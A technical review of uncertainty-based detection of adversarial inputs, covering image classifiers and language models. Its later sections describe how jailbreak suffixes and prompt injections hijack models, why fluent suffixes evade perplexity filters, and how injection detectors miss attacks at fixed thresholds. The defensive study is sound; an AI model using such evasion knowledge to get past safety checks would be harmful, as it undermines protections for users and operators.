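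Such a classifier would be less surprising if unlimited computation at prediction time could account for its robustness, but Tramèr doubts that it could. The classifier built from the detector needs no more training data than the detector did, and robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the remaining difficulty is generalising to new images. This evidence concerns current methods and doesn't prove that more computation couldn't help.

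The argument also needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of size for adversarial patches (stickers that cover part of a scene) does not. The theorem concerns the worst permitted change, so it doesn't limit how well a detector can catch fixed attacks.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr compared the results reported for 14 detectors with the best classifiers known in 2021 at half the perturbation budget. Twelve of these results implied a classifier more robust than the best then known, although none of the papers claimed such an advance.

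Many of the papers give only error rates, so Tramèr converted them with the bound

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate − clean error rate

One CIFAR-10 detector missed up to 19% of attacks at a Euclidean budget of 4, with false alarms on up to 20% of clean images and a clean error rate of 5%. Those rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, whereas the best classifier reached only 10% at a budget of 2. On MNIST, the same detector reportedly detected 95% of attacks at a budget of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and no detector can flag such an 8 as an attack without also rejecting ordinary 8s.

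The margins vary more than Tramèr's summary, "far beyond the state-of-the-art", suggests. A CIFAR-10 detector from 2019 implied 75% robust accuracy, while the best classifier reached 30%. For Feinman and colleagues' detector, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken, the figures were 43% and 36%. For one ImageNet detector, they were 7% and 5%. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of worst-case robustness. The count is therefore best taken as a measure of how far success against fixed attacks overstates robustness.

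Certified defences come with a mathematical proof for each input, so weak attacks cannot inflate their scores. In 2021, the best certified classifier on CIFAR-10 had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the perturbations were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. The option to reject inputs therefore let the detector handle perturbations about twice as large with nearly the same accuracy, which matches the factor of two in the theorem.

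### Why adversarial training makes a classifier underconfident

If robust detection requires something close to robust classification, a defender might start with an adversarially trained classifier and ask whether its uncertainty estimates are more trustworthy. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues argue that they are in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), beginning with a theory for two classes.

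Let z be the true probability that an input belongs to class A, and α the probability that the classifier gives to A. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss at α = z. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by β. The expected loss becomes

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the classifier's best answer is 0.74, and its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.573 nats. This is because the formula is equivalent to α = (1 − β)z + β(1 − z), so the classifier should predict as if someone had flipped a fraction β of the labels.

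Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps against both attacks that raise uncertainty and attacks that lower it. With two classes, entropy peaks at the decision boundary, so an attacker who cannot reach the boundary cannot raise entropy to its maximum. An attacker who wants to lower entropy has to start from a higher value. This second argument is weaker, because a detector responds to differences in entropy between inputs, and raising every input's entropy doesn't by itself make an attacked input stand out. The theory also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, with the same β for both classes.

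They tested 23 classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models, with attacks that raised or lowered the entropy of each image's prediction as far as possible. The uncertainty span is the difference between the two resulting entropies. Here are five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, attacked at 8/255. The confidence gap is accuracy minus average confidence, so a positive gap means underconfidence.

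| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Confidence gap, clean | Confidence gap, entropy lowered | Mean span (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.368 |
| ResNet-18, 2022 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.335 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.555 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2023 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.920 |
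| ResNet-50, 2019 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.821 |

The 71.1% was the highest accuracy under attack of any CIFAR-10 model tested. It is a large improvement on earlier classifiers, but one of Tramèr's 14 detectors would still imply 81% accuracy at the larger budget of 10/255.

As the theory predicts, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and seven of the eight ImageNet models were underconfident on clean images. Most of the CIFAR-10 models didn't become overconfident even when the attack lowered their entropy. But a small span alone doesn't make uncertainty useful, because a model that gave every input the same entropy would have a span of zero. The ResNet-18 has the smallest span in the table but the largest confidence gap. High accuracy under attack doesn't guarantee a small span, as the 2023 WideResNet shows.

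A more direct test measured how well entropy separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes while an attack lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images. For five of the six models, the AUROC fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68. This is much better than the reversed rankings that the same group had produced on ordinary networks in 2023. For the sixth model, the WideResNet with the large span, it fell from 0.840 to 0.348. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, the other five models reached only 0.60 to 0.78 even with no attack, so their uncertainty was hard to manipulate but carried little information about digits.

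All these results use the entropy of a single network, which Ledda and colleagues treat as aleatoric uncertainty. They left epistemic uncertainty for later work because the available robust models give no estimate of it. They also didn't test whether entropy separates misclassified adversarial inputs from clean ones.

### Rejecting clean images that the model gets right

Underconfidence becomes a problem when a system rejects every prediction below a fixed confidence, such as 0.7. With β = 0.2, α reaches 0.7 only when the true probability is at least 0.83. If β is above 0.3, the system rejects even a perfectly clear picture, with z = 1.

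The 2022 ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 86% and a confidence gap of 0.39, so its average confidence is near 0.47. At most two-thirds of its predictions can therefore have a confidence of 0.7 or more. The system would reject at least a third of clean images, most of which it would have classified correctly.

The owner can solve this by lowering the limit if β is the same for every input, because the order of the predictions doesn't change. In practice β varies, because some images lie closer to a decision boundary than others. A clear photograph with z = 1 and β = 0.4 gets a confidence of 0.6, while a more ambiguous one with z = 0.9 and β = 0.1 gets 0.82. Any limit that rejects the ambiguous photograph therefore also rejects the clear one. Tramèr's detector built from a robust classifier also rejects clean inputs because they are near a boundary, even when their class is obvious to a person.

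### Treating the attacker as random

Adversarial training trains a model against one worst-case change to each input. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) replaces that change with a distribution, p(x′ | x, w), over the altered inputs x′ that an attacker might send when the original is x and the model has weights w.

The first is to train on inputs drawn from this distribution. The objective is the one for variational inference, with altered inputs in place of clean ones:

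E_q[Σ E_x′ log p(y | x′, w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The sum runs over the training examples. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which the attacker always picks the worst change and q puts all its probability on one setting of the weights.

The second defence leaves training alone and reasons backwards from the input received. For each setting of the weights, it averages the model's predictions on possible originals x_i, weighting each by how likely the attacker was to turn it into x′:

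p(y | x′) ≈ Σ w_i p(y | x_i), with w_i = p(x′ | x_i, w) / Σ_k p(x′ | x_k, w)

This resembles Tramèr's search for an accepted point near x′, except that the candidates are training images. It takes a lot of memory and computation for a similar reason, because the system has to store the whole training set and compare every new input with it. The online version in the table below also gives more influence to weight settings that better explain the input.

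Arce and colleagues tested both defences on MNIST, using small Bayesian networks and limiting each attack to a Euclidean distance of 2 from the original image. The loss in the table is the average negative log probability of the correct digit.

| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Loss, clean | Loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
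| Training on a random mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Training against a learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Reasoning back to the original, online | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The accuracies favour the new defences, but the adversarial training used for comparison is a weak version with only one-step attacks. Under PGD, every row has a loss above 2.30, which is what a model would get by giving all ten digits equal probability. The last defence is the most accurate under attack, but its loss exceeds 2.30 even on clean digits. With 89% of its answers right, it could have a loss of 3.46 only if it were extremely confident when wrong, so its uncertainty would be a poor guide to which answers to reject.

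Arce and colleagues also mixed digits with pictures of clothing and rejected the half with the highest entropy. The attack tried to make the model misclassify the digits and be uncertain about them, but be certain about the clothes. The two training defences that used a mixture of attacks or a learned attacker had the highest accuracy on the accepted inputs at every attack strength. In this test the model should accept an attacked digit and classify it correctly, so high accuracy doesn't mean that entropy detects attacks.

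### Accuracy and AUROC under evidential adversarial training

Evidential adversarial training, the Dirichlet method of Sournac and colleagues, has a similar aim. Their AUROC is the probability that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, whether or not anyone has altered the image. These are their results for four methods on CIFAR-10, with basic data augmentation and an attack budget of 8/255. TRADES penalises differences between a network's clean and attacked predictions, and IKL-AT is a 2024 refinement of that idea.

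| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.868 | 0.975 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.814 | 0.932 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.857 | 0.970 |

IKL-AT classifies attacked images more accurately than standard adversarial training, but its uncertainty estimates are worse at identifying misclassified images. The evidential method nearly matches IKL-AT on the first measure and standard adversarial training on the second, and it has the highest accuracy on clean images. Its uncertainty estimates don't separate mistakes from correct predictions better than those of standard adversarial training, which had the higher AUROC, averaged over clean and attacked images, in three of the four augmentation set-ups.

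Sournac and colleagues' claim of better uncertainty rests mainly on another measure, AUGRC. This is the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible rejection rate, so lower is better. For accuracy a, it splits exactly into

AUGRC = (1 − a)²/2 + a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC)

The first term depends only on accuracy and would remain even if the ranking were perfect. Under AutoAttack, standard adversarial training scores 11.7% + 0.6% = 12.3%, and the evidential method scores 10.0% + 0.7% = 10.7%. This improvement comes entirely from making fewer mistakes. IKL-AT scores 9.6% + 1.7% = 11.3%, so the evidential method's gain over it comes from better ranking.

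The AUROCs of 0.93 and above also depend on the attack. In another augmentation set-up, standard adversarial training had an AUGRC of 12.2% under AutoAttack but 15.5% under 100 steps of PGD. AutoAttack causes more misclassifications, so the higher AUGRC under PGD must come from worse ranking of inputs by uncertainty. This is consistent with PGD's tendency to push inputs far past the decision boundary.

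Even under AutoAttack, a system that ranks its predictions well can use few of them. Sournac and colleagues calculated what share of attacked images a classifier could accept while keeping its error rate on the accepted images at 5%. Three strong earlier methods, including IKL-AT, could accept between 18% and 26%, and the evidential method could accept more.

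## Does uncertainty flag adversarial text given to language models?

An attacker can change a pixel by one level out of 255, but can only change a language model's input by replacing, adding or removing whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Text also has no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes. Swapping a few words for synonyms is the closest equivalent to a small perturbation, and density-based detectors exist for such swaps, but attacks on language models often add a whole passage that anyone could see.

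The attacker's goals differ too. A jailbreak tries to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection places instructions in material, such as an email, that the model processes for a user, so that the model follows the attacker instead.

A language model predicts the next token at every position, so a detector gets about 200 entropies from a 200-token prompt, compared with one from an image classifier's prediction on a photograph. Researchers can also read a prediction from each of the language model's layers. But high entropy is normal in text, since thousands of words could follow a phrase like "My sister bought a". As with images, a single model's entropy doesn't distinguish this ambiguity from epistemic uncertainty, so some detectors look for unusual patterns in entropy instead of high values.

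### Adding up small rises in entropy

Some jailbreaks add a suffix to a harmful request, using an algorithm to choose the suffix's tokens. Early suffixes often looked like gibberish, so they had high perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens, so it is high when the model assigns the tokens low probabilities. Newer algorithms produce fluent suffixes whose perplexity is in the normal range.

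Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting rise in entropy instead. Their baseline comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message. They take the median entropy of its tokens, μ₀, and measure the spread, σ₀, as 1.4826 times the median distance from μ₀. The factor makes σ₀ match the standard deviation when the entropies follow a bell curve. Each token t in the user's message, with entropy H_t, then gets a standardised score, and the detector keeps a running total W_t that starts at zero and cannot fall below it:

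Z_t = (H_t − μ₀) / σ₀

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t − k)

The detector raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h. A larger constant k makes the detector less sensitive to small rises, and the main experiments use k = 0. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and have used it since the 1950s to spot lasting shifts in a series of measurements.

Suppose the system prompt has entropies of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 nats. Then μ₀ is 2.0, the median distance from it is 0.5, and σ₀ is 0.741. Suppose also that the threshold is 5 and an adversarial suffix begins at the fifth token of the user's message.

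| Token | Entropy | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.3 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.6 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.81 | 2.29 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 1.62 | 3.91 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.35 | 5.26 |

The detector raises the alarm at token 8, although no single entropy is far above the highest in the system prompt. One isolated token with an entropy of 5.0 would raise the total from zero to only 4.05. The total was last zero at token 4, so the detector also estimates that the suffix starts at token 5, which is correct here.

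Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested six open models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,012 adversarial prompts from five families of attack. They chose an equal number of harmless prompts to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks, so overall perplexity did no better than chance. The stronger baseline was windowed perplexity, which scores a prompt by its least likely stretch of 1 to 20 tokens. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a detector that flags every prompt in a balanced set scores 0.67.

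| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Entropy CUSUM, F1 | Entropy CUSUM, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The detector seems to respond to the suffix rather than the harmful request before it. On LLaMA-2-7B, every alarm on an adversarial prompt fell inside the suffix. But the improvement comes mostly from the running total, not from entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also applied CUSUM on the same model to each token's negative log probability instead of entropy. This measures how improbable the token was, not how uncertain the prediction was, and it raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.87 and AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92. They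 kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

About 20% of the prompts the detector flagged on LLaMA-2-7B were harmless. Combined with the F1 of 0.82, this implies that the detector caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts.

When the researchers set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below windowed perplexity. Part of this drop occurs because each family has only 100 to 312 prompts, and F1 falls when attacks make up a smaller share of the test set, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. With 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, the same 84% detection rate and 22% false-alarm rate would give an F1 of only 0.57.

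### The trend of entropy in the middle layers

The order of the entropies may matter even without a sudden shift. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) computed an entropy for every token at eight layers of a model. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a layer's internal activations, skipping the layers in between, to get a rough version of the prediction at that depth.

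They compared the level and spread of these entropies with their trend. One trend measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of token pairs in which entropy rises from the earlier token to the later one, minus the share in which it falls. Another, monotonicity, is the share of steps between consecutive tokens that go in a chosen direction. For example, in the sequence of entropies 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, nine of the ten pairs fall and one rises, so τ = −0.8. Three of the four steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.75. Rearranging the sequence as 3, 5, 2, 4.5 and 4 leaves the mean and variance unchanged but makes τ zero.

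The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the harmless ones from UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak. About 69% of the way through the layers, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. Kendall's τ was more consistent, at 0.798 on Llama, 0.752 on Qwen and 0.796 on Gemma. For AdvBench against UltraChat, mean entropy varied more between models, at 0.669, 0.889 and 0.617 in the same order.

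Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that mean and variance carry little signal and that the trend in intermediate layers carries more, but their fuller results support a narrower claim. Mean entropy in the final layer averaged 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, not far below the best trend measure. On Gemma, the maximum entropy in the chosen middle layer reached 0.842, better than any of the main trend measures. These averages may be somewhat too high, since none is below 0.5, which suggests the researchers used whichever direction worked better for each comparison.

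For the trend measures too, the direction that indicates a harmful prompt varies by model. Harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy on Llama and Qwen but rising entropy on Gemma, so a defender has to determine the direction for each model in advance.

It is also unclear whether the trend is related to attacks. The harmful prompts were requests for unsafe content, and nobody checked whether they got past a model's safety training. When the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose benign prompts resemble harmful ones, the average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to 0.5. On Llama it was 0.090 against StrongREJECT, which means the harmless prompt looked more suspicious than the harmful one in about 91% of pairs. The measure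 was probably picking up some other difference between the collections, such as prompt length.

### A good ranking and a leaky gate

When a language model sorts text into categories, the probability of its chosen label is a simpler signal of uncertainty. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether low confidence reveals prompt injection. Five systems sorted articles from the standard AG News dataset into four topics. The attacker added text meant to make the system choose a particular wrong topic, and each success counted as a hijack.

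Across five families of injected text, low confidence distinguished hijacked answers from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.90 on gpt-6-luna, 0.87 on Kimi-K3 and 0.86 on Qwen3.8-Flash. The researchers accessed these three recent models through providers' interfaces. They also ran two systems themselves, and the AUROC was 0.90 on a small classifier but only 0.55 on a model called open-bosun. Entropy performed about as well as confidence.

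They then used the score to withhold low-confidence answers, with a threshold set on 100 separate clean articles so that it would withhold at most 5% of clean answers. Against a simple injected note, this method missed 67% of hijacks on gpt-6-luna, 51% on Kimi-K3 and 70% on Qwen3.8-Flash, even though the AUROC for the same hijacks was between 0.80 and 0.91.

As described earlier, a detector with a high AUROC can still miss attacks because of a few unusual clean inputs. Most clean answers had a confidence close to 1.00, so a hijacked answer at 0.80 ranked as more suspicious than nearly all of them. But the least confident clean answers forced the threshold down to between 0.62 and 0.70, so the hijacked answer passed. Ambiguous clean inputs, which Smith and Gal blamed for false alarms in image detectors, may cause the same problem here.

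The exact miss rates are uncertain because only a handful of calibration articles determines the threshold. The 95% intervals for the three models range from 21% to 100%. Four runs with different articles, text positions or thresholds gave miss rates between 42% and 76%, so the misses are not due to one particular threshold.

Low confidence is also worse at separating adversarial text from clean text when the task is harder. On questions from Yahoo Answers, where the systems classified only 71–78% of clean inputs correctly, its AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.75, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 on an easy set of encyclopaedia entries. Detectors of this kind weaken further when attackers design their text to evade them.

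### When the threshold comes from other data

A gate can also fail because its threshold no longer suits the inputs. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied separate classifiers that estimate the probability that a text contains an attack. He set each classifier's threshold to give 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts, then kept it fixed while the inputs changed. In the hardest test, emails and tables contained hidden instructions that changed the form of the model's output, for example by making it answer in another language. He tested three released detectors and Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model from 2024, which he asked whether each text contained an injection.

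| Detector | Attacks missed, ordinary prompts | Attacks missed, documents | False alarms, documents | AUROC, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53.2% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 83.7% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31.2% | 80.5% | 0.1% | 0.909 |

The three released detectors ranked the documents poorly. Biswas found that they responded mainly to harmful wording, which these instructions lacked. The judge ranked the documents well but still missed four in five attacks because its scores had shifted, which made the old threshold too strict. A threshold set on clean documents would have caught more attacks at the original false-alarm rate of 1%.

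Biswas stresses that when the detectors missed an attack, they were nearly certain it was safe, with an average probability of at least 0.99. For the released detectors, the thresholds explain almost all of this. ProtectAI-v2 flagged any text with an attack probability of 0.028 or more, so it could only miss an attack that it gave at least a 0.972 probability of being safe. For the larger Prompt Guard, the minimum was 0.996.

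His warning about calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and the actual frequency of attacks, is more useful. On documents containing scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had an error of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so an average error of 0.907 on them adds just 0.065 to the overall figure. The attack-only figure can also be misleading, because a detector that gave every document a score of 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated but have an error of 0.93 on attacks.

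### What recalibration can and cannot repair

*From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports a similar gap at low false-alarm rates. On a mixture of prompt-injection datasets, every method caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks when allowed 1% false alarms, and the paper concludes that none could block inputs automatically. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high where attacks are rare, as the earlier base-rate example showed.

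*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also found detectors with high AUROCs that did poorly under strict limits, and suggests that bad calibration is the cause. It mentions temperature scaling as a possible remedy but did not test it. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw output z by a positive constant T, so that the score becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

This kind of recalibration changes the scores but not their order. If the defender then picks a new threshold with the same false-alarm rate on the same data, the detector flags the same inputs as before. Recalibration can therefore help when a threshold comes from other data, as with Biswas's judge, but not when some clean inputs score higher than the attacks, as in Yao and colleagues' gate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets thresholds for jailbreak detectors on both curated prompts and real users' prompts, which can show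 how much the choice of calibration data matters.

A detector too unreliable to block inputs can still be used to select which ones to check further. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy score to choose which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a separate language model that checks for unsafe content. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them adversarial, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, while the share of alarms that were real rose from 77% to 81%.

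## What do unnoticed outliers in the training data do to detection?

A large training set almost always contains unnoticed outliers, which are atypical or mislabelled examples. They can weaken a detector by inflating its estimate of how much normal inputs vary, making strange inputs look familiar, training the classifier on wrong labels, or shifting the detector's threshold.

Each effect is easy to calculate in a toy example, but its size in practice is hard to judge. No published experiment appears to vary the share of outliers in the training data and measure how well uncertainty estimates then detect adversarial inputs. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from a text detector that discounts unusual training examples, studies of out-of-distribution detection under label noise, and guarantees about poisoned data.

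### Inflated spread

Some detectors fit a bell curve to the features of the training examples and flag any input that lies too many standard deviations from the centre. Suppose that a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean data, but that 5% of the training examples are outliers with the value 10. The fitted mean is then 0.5 and the fitted variance is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10² − 0.5² = 5.70

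which gives a standard deviation of 2.39. A test value of 4 would be 4 standard deviations from the centre of the clean data, but it is only 1.5 from the centre of the fitted curve. If the detector flags anything beyond 3 standard deviations, an attacker can now raise the feature to 7.7 instead of 3. The outliers also partly hide themselves, because a value of 10 is only 4 standard deviations from the fitted mean.

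With a single feature, the larger standard deviation does not affect the AUROC, since dividing every distance by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. With several features, the ranking can change if the outliers inflate some standard deviations more than others. For example, a second, independent feature might have the same distribution in outliers and clean examples, so the outliers inflate only the first feature's standard deviation. Under a curve fitted to clean data, an adversarial input at (4, 0) has a distance of 4.0 and a clean input at (0, 2.5) has a distance of 2.5, so the adversarial input looks more suspicious. Under a curve fitted to the contaminated data, the distances are 1.5 and 2.5, so the clean input does.

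### Fitting the curve to the most compact examples

With many features, the equivalent of counting standard deviations is the Mahalanobis distance d, given by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the input's list of features, μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is a way to estimate μ and Σ when some examples may be bad. Out of n training examples, it picks the h whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant and ignores the rest. The determinant grows with the volume that the bell curve takes up, so this selects the most compact group of h examples.

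For a single feature, the determinant is the variance, so the MCD uses the h values with the smallest variance. Suppose the training values are −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 14, and h is 4. All seven values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5.0, which puts a test value of 4 only 0.4 standard deviations from the mean. The four most compact values are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.71, which puts the test value 5.7 standard deviations away. This overstates the distance, because the six values other than 14 have a standard deviation of 1.3, which would put the test value 3.1 standard deviations away. The MCD discards genuine variation along with the outlier, so the usual algorithm finishes by adding back examples close to the fitted centre and estimating again.

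Several thousand examples have too many possible subsets to try them all, so the algorithm starts from a trial subset. It fits the mean and covariance to that subset, measures the distance of every example, keeps the h nearest as the new subset, and repeats until the subset stops changing. It does this from several starting subsets and keeps the best result.

In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) used the MCD to detect attacks that replace words while trying to preserve the meaning. They tested it on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which classified film reviews (IMDB and SST-2), restaurant reviews (Yelp) and news headlines (AG-News). They reduced the 768 features that feed the classifier's final layer to 100 with kernel principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of features, including nonlinear ones, that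 explain most of the variation. They then used the MCD to fit a separate bell curve to each class, with h set to slightly more than half of the examples. The detector flags a text if its features are improbable under the curve for the predicted class.

To measure what each step added, they also tested a plain bell curve and a version with the reduced features but without the MCD. These are averages over four fixed attacks, or three on SST-2, with detection rates at 10% false alarms:

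| Data | Model | AUROC, plain curve | AUROC, reduced features | AUROC, with MCD as well | Attacks caught without MCD | Attacks caught with MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT | 0.940 | 0.962 | 0.971 | 93% | 94% |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.939 | 0.974 | 0.981 | 97% | 97% |
| AG-News | BERT | 0.926 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 94% | 95% |
| AG-News | RoBERTa | 0.924 | 0.948 | 0.952 | 84% | 90% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.851 | 51% | 56% |
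| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.867 | 54% | 65% |

The MCD raised the AUROC in 18 of the 22 combinations of data, model and attack. The four exceptions were all on AG-News, and the largest loss was 0.009. On average the MCD added 0.010 to the AUROC, while reducing the features added 0.033, so most of the improvement over a plain bell curve did not come from handling outliers. The MCD made more difference at a fixed false-alarm rate. Against one attack on the RoBERTa headline classifier, it raised the detection rate from 78% to 89%.

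These results show that discounting unusual training examples helps, but they don't show that contamination was the problem. When Yoo and colleagues plotted the features, only a few examples were badly out of place, while many deviated mildly from the bell curve. Real features often have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, even in a dataset without errors, and the MCD would help in that case too. Adding known outliers in increasing numbers could distinguish between the two explanations.

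The MCD also didn't make the detector less sensitive to adaptive attacks. Yoo and colleagues let one attack on the IMDB classifiers continue past the decision boundary until the model gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9. With the MCD, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.947 for BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 for RoBERTa. The AUROC fell less with the plain bell curve but was still lower than with the MCD. Yoo and colleagues concede that an attacker with full access to the model could evade the detector by attacking its score directly, though the resulting text would be clumsier and a person might notice.

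### When single features are wrong

Discarding whole examples works badly if the errors affect individual features. If each example has 100 features and 1% of feature values are wrong, scattered at random, only 37% of the examples (0.99¹⁰⁰) are free of errors, so any subset that contains half of the examples must include bad ones. If 5% of the values are wrong, fewer than 1% of the examples are error-free.

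Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, therefore build detectors on two versions of the MCD. The casewise version is the one described above, which keeps or drops whole examples. The cellwise version can drop a single value and keep the rest of the example. It predicts each value z from the example's other features, and if the prediction is ẑ with variance C, it keeps z when

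ln C + ln 2π + (z − ẑ)²/C < b

and otherwise treats it as missing. The constant b is the penalty for dropping a value of that feature. Zhang and colleagues set it so that the method drops only a small share of values when the data are clean. For a share of 1%, the rule amounts to dropping values more than about 2.6 standard deviations from their prediction. The method must also keep at least h values of every feature, which prevents it from achieving a good fit by discarding most of the data.

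The choice of h depends on how much contamination one expects. Keeping 75% of the examples makes better use of the data when contamination is mild. Keeping about half gives the casewise MCD the highest possible breakdown point, which is the share of bad data an estimator can withstand before its error can become arbitrarily large. The ordinary mean has a breakdown point of practically zero, because a single extreme enough example can move it any distance.

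Zhang and colleagues extend both versions to several classes at once, so that the classes share information about how their features vary together, and prove that these joint estimators have high breakdown points. They report that the framework is effective for adversarial examples, machine-written text, hallucinations and watermarks. The proofs show that outliers can do only limited damage to the estimated means and covariances, but they don't guarantee any particular detection rate. The framework also trains a final classifier on the distances of both normal and adversarial inputs, so unlike Yoo and colleagues' detector, it needs examples of attacks.

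### Strange inputs that look familiar

A stray training example can also lower the uncertainty of everything near it. A Gaussian process shows this most clearly because its uncertainty has an exact formula, which Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) give in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*. For a new input x*, the variance is

v(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, X) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x*)

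The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are, X is the list of training inputs, K is the matrix of their pairwise similarities, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the noise variance. In regression, the labels don't appear in this formula.

Suppose that an input has a similarity of 1 to itself and almost 0 to anything far away, and that σ² is 0.1. Far from the training data the variance is 1. If one stray training example sits there, the variance at that point drops to

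1 − 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.09

and it does so whatever the label of the stray example. The model is then almost as certain there as it would be among ordinary training examples, on the strength of one data point that may be an error.

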